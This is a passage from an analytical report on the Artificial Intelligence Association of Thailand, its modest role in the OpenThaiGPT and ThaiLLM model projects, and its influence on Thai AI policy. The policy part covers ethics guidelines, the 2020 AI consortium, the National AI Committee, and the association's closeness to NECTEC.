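The written credits for version 1.5 no longer included AIAT or NECTEC. Yuenyong and colleagues thank Siam AI for the computing and do not credit AIAT with any data, money or trainees. The conference version, *OpenThaiGPT 1.5* (Yuenyong, Viriyayudhakorn and colleagues, 2026), has the same four authors. One of them, Piyatumrong, had discussed the project as a NECTEC researcher in 2023 but was now at the Big Data Institute, a separate state body. NECTEC's early involvement may therefore have had some lasting influence through Piyatumrong.

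*OpenThaiGPT 1.6 and R1* (Yuenyong, Chay-intr and Viriyayudhakorn, 2025) describes the next release, which has one model for general use and another for reasoning. The team made the general model with task arithmetic, which combines models by adding together the parameter changes from separate rounds of training, and trained the reasoning model in several stages. Yuenyong, of Mahidol University, and Viriyayudhakorn are the only authors named on every release from May 2023 to this one, so they have the best claim to be OpenThaiGPT's builders.

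### ThaiLLM and OpenThai 2.0

In April 2026 NSTDA launched ThaiLLM, a pair of Thai base models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, the Big Data Institute, MHESI and NECTEC were among the partners, and a state digital development fund supported the work. Other developers can build on ThaiLLM by doing only the instruction tuning, without the expensive training on Thai text.

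NSTDA says the training data contains over 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, all in Thai. Featherless' *ThaiLLM 8B* (2025), a page from a company that hosts models, gives about 63 billion tokens for the smaller model, 24 billion of them English. NSTDA's figure may cover both models or a later round of training. Featherless also says the smaller model is built on Alibaba's Qwen3, so even the state's "home-grown" model depends on foreign work. The extra training brought a gain of about 17 points on Thai exams and seems to have helped much more than the tuning did in OpenThaiGPT 1.5.

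The Nation's *ThaiLLM launched to strengthen Thailand's national AI capacity* (2026) lists four chat models built on ThaiLLM by its launch: AIEAT's OpenThaiGPT, NECTEC's Pathumma, and one each from SCB 10X and KBTG, the technology arms of two Thai banking groups. Three years after launching OpenThaiGPT together, AIEAT and NECTEC were each offering their own model on the same foundation. The OpenThaiGPT model was still a research preview, according to Featherless' *openthaigpt thaillm 8b instruct v0.7.2 research preview* (2025). NECTEC has continued to develop Pathumma, and its *Pathumma llm 4b 4.0.0* can take images as well as text.

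AIAT is not among the partners named at ThaiLLM's launch, which is a little surprising because the project included a good deal of teaching. The Nation reports that more than 700 people took part in development, while NSTDA describes them as students and researchers who took courses ranging from basic use to advanced work. NSTDA's account is more specific and probably more accurate. AIAT would have been a natural choice to teach such courses, and some of its graduates may have attended.

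In August 2026 iApp and AIEAT released OpenThai 2.0, a 27-billion-parameter model that reads documents and images as well as text. iApp built it and AIEAT joined the launch, according to iApp Technology's *OpenThai 2.0*. The model is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 instead of ThaiLLM, and Siam AI again supplied the computing. A companion model for Thai law has ThaiLLM in its name, so iApp has probably not abandoned the state's model altogether.

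In iApp's tests, OpenThai 2.0 scored 84.2% on Thai national exams, compared with 82.0% for Qwen3.8 and 66.0% for Pathumma, though that version of Pathumma has less than a third as many parameters. For Thai handwriting, iApp Technology's *OpenThai2.0* (2026) reports that the share of characters the model misread fell from 64.9% to 26.1%, compared with 5.4% for Typhoon-OCR, SCB 10X's specialised model. Local training appears to help most on tasks like this, where the foreign model was weak to begin with.

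The project remains active. Its developers released two document-reading models, version 2.1, on 18 November 2026, and maintain a public ranking of Thai models, OpenThai's *Thai AI Leaderboard*. They call the ranking a self-evaluation and include results in which competitors' models beat theirs. They name iApp as the developer and AIEAT as its partner at the launch, but do not mention AIAT.

AIAT's documented involvement in OpenThaiGPT consists of a partnership and a collaborator's credit in 2023, and a hackathon in 2024. AIAT may also have supplied volunteers, which would fit its main strength, training people. Confirming that would require checking the project's contributors against AIAT's membership and the Super AI Engineer graduate lists. On the present evidence, iApp and a few university researchers did most of the building, and AIAT had at most a supporting role.

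## AIAT's part in Thai AI policy

AIAT has contributed to Thai AI policy mainly through individual members and through Super AI Engineer, which the government adopted as a national programme. It also produced a white paper on AI ethics, but there is little sign that the government used it. NECTEC has a much more direct role, as secretary to the committee that steers the national plan.

### The ethics white paper

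One of AIAT's founding aims was to advise public agencies, and the white paper is its earliest known work on a policy question. The paper existed by 21 October 2019, when Theeramunkong, then AIAT's president, cited it in a lecture at Mahidol University. Its exact date, its sponsor and most of its contents are unclear.

The lecture used only chapter 3, which NECTEC's Marukatat wrote with two university colleagues. Four slides reproduce the chapter's figures on AI research papers, including a breakdown by Thai university and a comparison across Asia. Counts of papers have little to do with ethics, so the white paper was probably in part a survey of Thai research.

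### The government's guideline

The government was preparing its own ethics guideline at about the same time. Work began in early 2019, according to *Balancing progress and human rights* (Linis-Dinco, 2024), a report for the human rights organisation Manushya Foundation. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Society worked with Mahidol University, and with Microsoft Thailand as an adviser, according to Bangkok Post's *First draft for AI ethics framed*. A national committee chaired by the prime minister then approved the principles. According to Open Development Mekong's *Thailand’s national AI ethics looks for cabinet approval* (2020), officials planned to seek cabinet endorsement by December 2020.

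The four named authors all came from Mahidol's engineering faculty. เกียรติสิน, จันสุทธิรางกูร and colleagues, in *Thailand AI Ethics Guideline*, set out six principles:

- competitiveness and sustainable development
- compliance with law, ethics and international standards
- transparency and accountability
- security and privacy
- fairness
- reliability

They turned these into 39 processes, of which 28 are for researchers, developers and service providers, six for regulators and five for users. Each process has activities graded by difficulty, so an organisation can begin with the easy ones. A user, for example, starts by working out what basic knowledge of AI they need, and at the fourth level takes an exam for a certificate.

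AIAT appears in neither the credits nor the 27 references. Three of the references are Microsoft texts, and others are guidelines from the European Union, Beijing, Dubai and Singapore. The only Thai references are two government strategies. AIAT's members may have commented on a draft, but the white paper doesn't seem to have been a source. This is a little odd, since Theeramunkong had presented part of the white paper at the authors' university, though in a different faculty.

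Hongladarom (2021), in *The Thailand national AI ethics guideline*, found the guideline "ambivalent and paradoxical", reflecting conflicting wishes to join the advanced economies and to keep traditional values. Linis-Dinco objected that compliance is voluntary and that the drafters left out several groups, especially workers' representatives.

### NSTDA's rules

A second ethics guideline, which NSTDA wrote for its own research, applies more directly to AIAT's people. NSTDA's announcement of 31 March 2022 put it into force for the agency's staff, including everyone at NECTEC. It also covers research partners, grant recipients, subcontractors, and companies that use space in NSTDA's science park. An AIAT member from a university who joins a NECTEC project therefore has to follow it.

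The guideline draws on the government's version and on one by a European Commission expert group, but it has more force within NSTDA than either. Researchers first decide whether their project counts as AI and how risky it is. They may not proceed with a system that poses an unacceptable risk, such as one that violates people's basic rights. The guideline has 38 rules for other projects. Eighteen are compulsory, but early-stage projects are exempt from three of these.

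NSTDA's published edition of the guideline (2022) lists 13 advisers. They include Theeramunkong, listed under his institute at Thammasat, and two people from NECTEC: its executive director, Wutiwiwatchai, and Piyawut Srichaikul. Hongladarom, the critic of the national guideline, was also an adviser. Arthit Suriyawongkul is listed for AIEAT, but nobody is listed for AIAT. Theeramunkong was still AIAT's president in September 2020, but it is unclear whether he held the post in 2022.

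### The consortium of 2020

AIAT played a more visible part in the Thai AI Consortium, which MHESI and 45 partners set up on 14 September 2020. The partners included universities, companies and professional associations. Anek Laothamatas, then MHESI minister, presided over the launch, according to QS-GEN's *Thammasat University Joins Thailand AI Consortium*, a promotional article about the university. Some partners also signed an agreement on an "AI Academy Alliance", which was to write a curriculum and set a standard for AI skills.

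Theeramunkong, speaking as AIAT's president, said the consortium would be a "headquarter" where organisations could exchange knowledge and resources and help one another develop software, and that this would eventually lead to an advanced AI industry. Anek said government research funding was around 30 billion baht, 19 billion of it under MHESI, and argued that Thailand led Southeast Asia in some scientific fields but trailed Singapore in others.

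QS-GEN describes Super AI Engineer as one of the consortium's first projects. But AIAT had planned to start the programme in June, three months before the consortium's launch, so the consortium was probably adopting an existing programme. Running programmes that government can adopt may be AIAT's most effective way to influence policy, because a ministry that wants more AI engineers can support a working programme much sooner than it can design one.

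In the National AI Action Plan of 2022, MHESI and the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society also call for a consortium to share knowledge and experience and to spread the use of AI. This is close to what Theeramunkong had described, but that doesn't show that AIAT supplied the idea. MHESI launched the first consortium and helped write the plan, so it could have carried the idea over by itself.

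The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AIAT, but it describes consultations with public agencies, academic experts, the private sector and associations of entrepreneurs. AIAT's members could have taken part as academic experts, while "associations of entrepreneurs" seems to describe AIEAT better than AIAT.

### The National AI Committee

The plan put a national committee in charge of policy and oversight, with a secretariat to do its daily work, and allowed for a subcommittee to help carry out the plan. The National AI Committee first met on 8 December 2022 under then prime minister Prayut Chan-o-cha. NSTDA reports that the committee approved a training plan and a central platform for AI services, which would run on the government's existing cloud system. Prayut also urged agencies to involve the public, especially young people, in designing the plan's activities.

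UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) differs slightly from NECTEC's own account of its role as secretary. It describes NSTDA and NECTEC as acting "on behalf of the MHESI secretariat team". The two accounts are compatible if MHESI is formally responsible and NECTEC does the work. A secretariat usually prepares the papers that a committee discusses, which gives NECTEC influence even without a vote.

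It is unclear whether AIAT has a seat on the committee or any subcommittee. NSTDA's account of the first meeting doesn't list the members. UNESCO counts over 40 participating stakeholders, so if AIAT is one of them, it has limited influence.

A committee seat may also have carried less influence than one would expect. In 2024 Wutiwiwatchai told the Bangkok Post that the plan's second phase was waiting for the prime minister to appoint a new committee. To avoid further delay, MHESI and the digital ministry were going to pay for the work from their own budgets. An ordinary member could have done little in the meantime, whereas NECTEC had staff, ministry money and a plan to expand the use of AI from two sectors to eight.

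### What AIAT says in public

AIAT's best-documented position is that Thailand should make AI as well as use it. Supnithi, by then AIAT's president, told the Bangkok Post in 2024 that the country could change from an active user of AI into a creator. NECTEC made the same case in that article, in nearly the same words.

The match is unsurprising, since NECTEC, AIAT, AIEAT and the Thai banking group SCBX were about to hold a joint AI forum that October, and it makes sense for hosts to agree on a message. But an outsider can therefore learn little from the call to become a creator about what AIAT thinks independently of NECTEC, especially as few people in Thai AI would argue for remaining a customer.

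AIAT's views on regulation are much less clear. The article's only point about governance comes from Wutiwiwatchai, who said that NECTEC would open a testing centre to check the standards of AI applications. Supnithi's reported remarks don't cover risk or law. It is unclear whether AIAT has since taken a position on Thailand's draft AI law or given evidence to parliament about it.

### Who else is heard

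Other groups have made quite specific proposals about AI regulation. One of the plan's targets is to bring at least one AI law or regulation into force. By June 2025 the government had drafted an AI act and held public hearings on parts of it, according to COFACT Thailand's *Summary of Proposals for the UNESCO Global Forum* (2025). COFACT, the National Press Council, the Thai Journalists Association and other media bodies jointly asked the government to prepare for the new law or extend existing ones, and to prioritize copyright so that original reporting keeps its value.

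Some experts worry more about bad AI regulation than about too little of it. Orlowski, in *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #1*, summarises a discussion that AI Singapore, a research programme, held in Bangkok with people from industry, government and academia. The participants feared that Thailand would copy the European Union's AI Act, as it had largely copied European data protection law, without adapting it to a poorer country. They also doubted that the state would enforce the laws it passed. Orlowski doesn't name the participants, so AIAT's members may have been among them. Google's charitable arm paid for the event, which is a possible conflict of interest because Orlowski warns against strict rules for technology companies.

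Linis-Dinco wants a dedicated AI law and a human rights impact assessment before every deployment, and wants the public, civil society and academics to help make the law in a process that goes beyond consultation. AIAT could contribute as a body of academics, but its members are not the workers whose absence Linis-Dinco criticises.

UNESCO consulted most widely, drawing on interviews, surveys and meetings with over 30 institutions in government, universities, business and civil society for its assessment. It found that Thai data protection law doesn't let people object to automated decisions, that agencies can buy AI systems without checking them for ethical problems, and that the public rarely has a say before the government starts using a system. UNESCO counts Super AI Engineer as a sign of progress. The report's acknowledgements don't mention AIAT, but UNESCO writes there that it had too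 many contributors to name.

The acknowledgements do show how central NECTEC is. It and NSTDA led the assessment in Thailand, gathering data and coordinating the agencies involved, while the Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy institute, worked on the analysis and recommendations. NECTEC was helping to assess a national effort that it also helps to run. UNESCO's involvement and the critical findings are somewhat reassuring, but NECTEC's dual role makes outside scrutiny more valuable.

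### Can AIAT criticise NECTEC?

AIAT would be a natural source of that scrutiny, and its overlap with NECTEC can be read in two ways. The favourable reading is that Thai AI is a small field in which people can coordinate easily. Theeramunkong's 2019 lecture, drawing on the 2014 history of the field, puts the number of researchers at around 400, with five to ten in a typical university group. NECTEC alone had about 100 AI researchers and data engineers in 2024. Even Theeramunkong had worked with the centre long before AIAT existed. Linis-Dinco notes that NECTEC supported a survey of Thai AI that he helped to conduct in 1999. A president who works at NECTEC can ask a colleague what the secretariat is planning, and can tell it early on if university researchers think a plan won't work.

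The less favourable reading is that AIAT may find it hard to criticise the agency that employs its president. This is an inference from Supnithi's two posts, and there is no documented case of AIAT holding back criticism because of them. A conflict could easily arise over funding, which university researchers and NECTEC both seek from MHESI. If AIAT's members thought NECTEC was getting too much of it, their president would have to argue against his own employer. Another could arise if the government followed UNESCO's recommendation to set up a system for monitoring and evaluating the national AI strategy. AIAT has the expertise to help, but Supnithi would be judging his colleagues' work.

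Both readings are probably partly right, but Supnithi's job is unlikely to be the main reason AIAT is friendly towards the state. The association was just as friendly under Theeramunkong, a university professor, who welcomed the consortium in 2020 as warmly as officials did. Money may matter more, since AIAT's largest programme has relied on public funding from its first year, and any president would hesitate to risk losing it.

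Electing a president from a university would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would be simpler for Supnithi to stand aside whenever AIAT comments on NECTEC's work or budget, and let a vice president from a university speak for the association.
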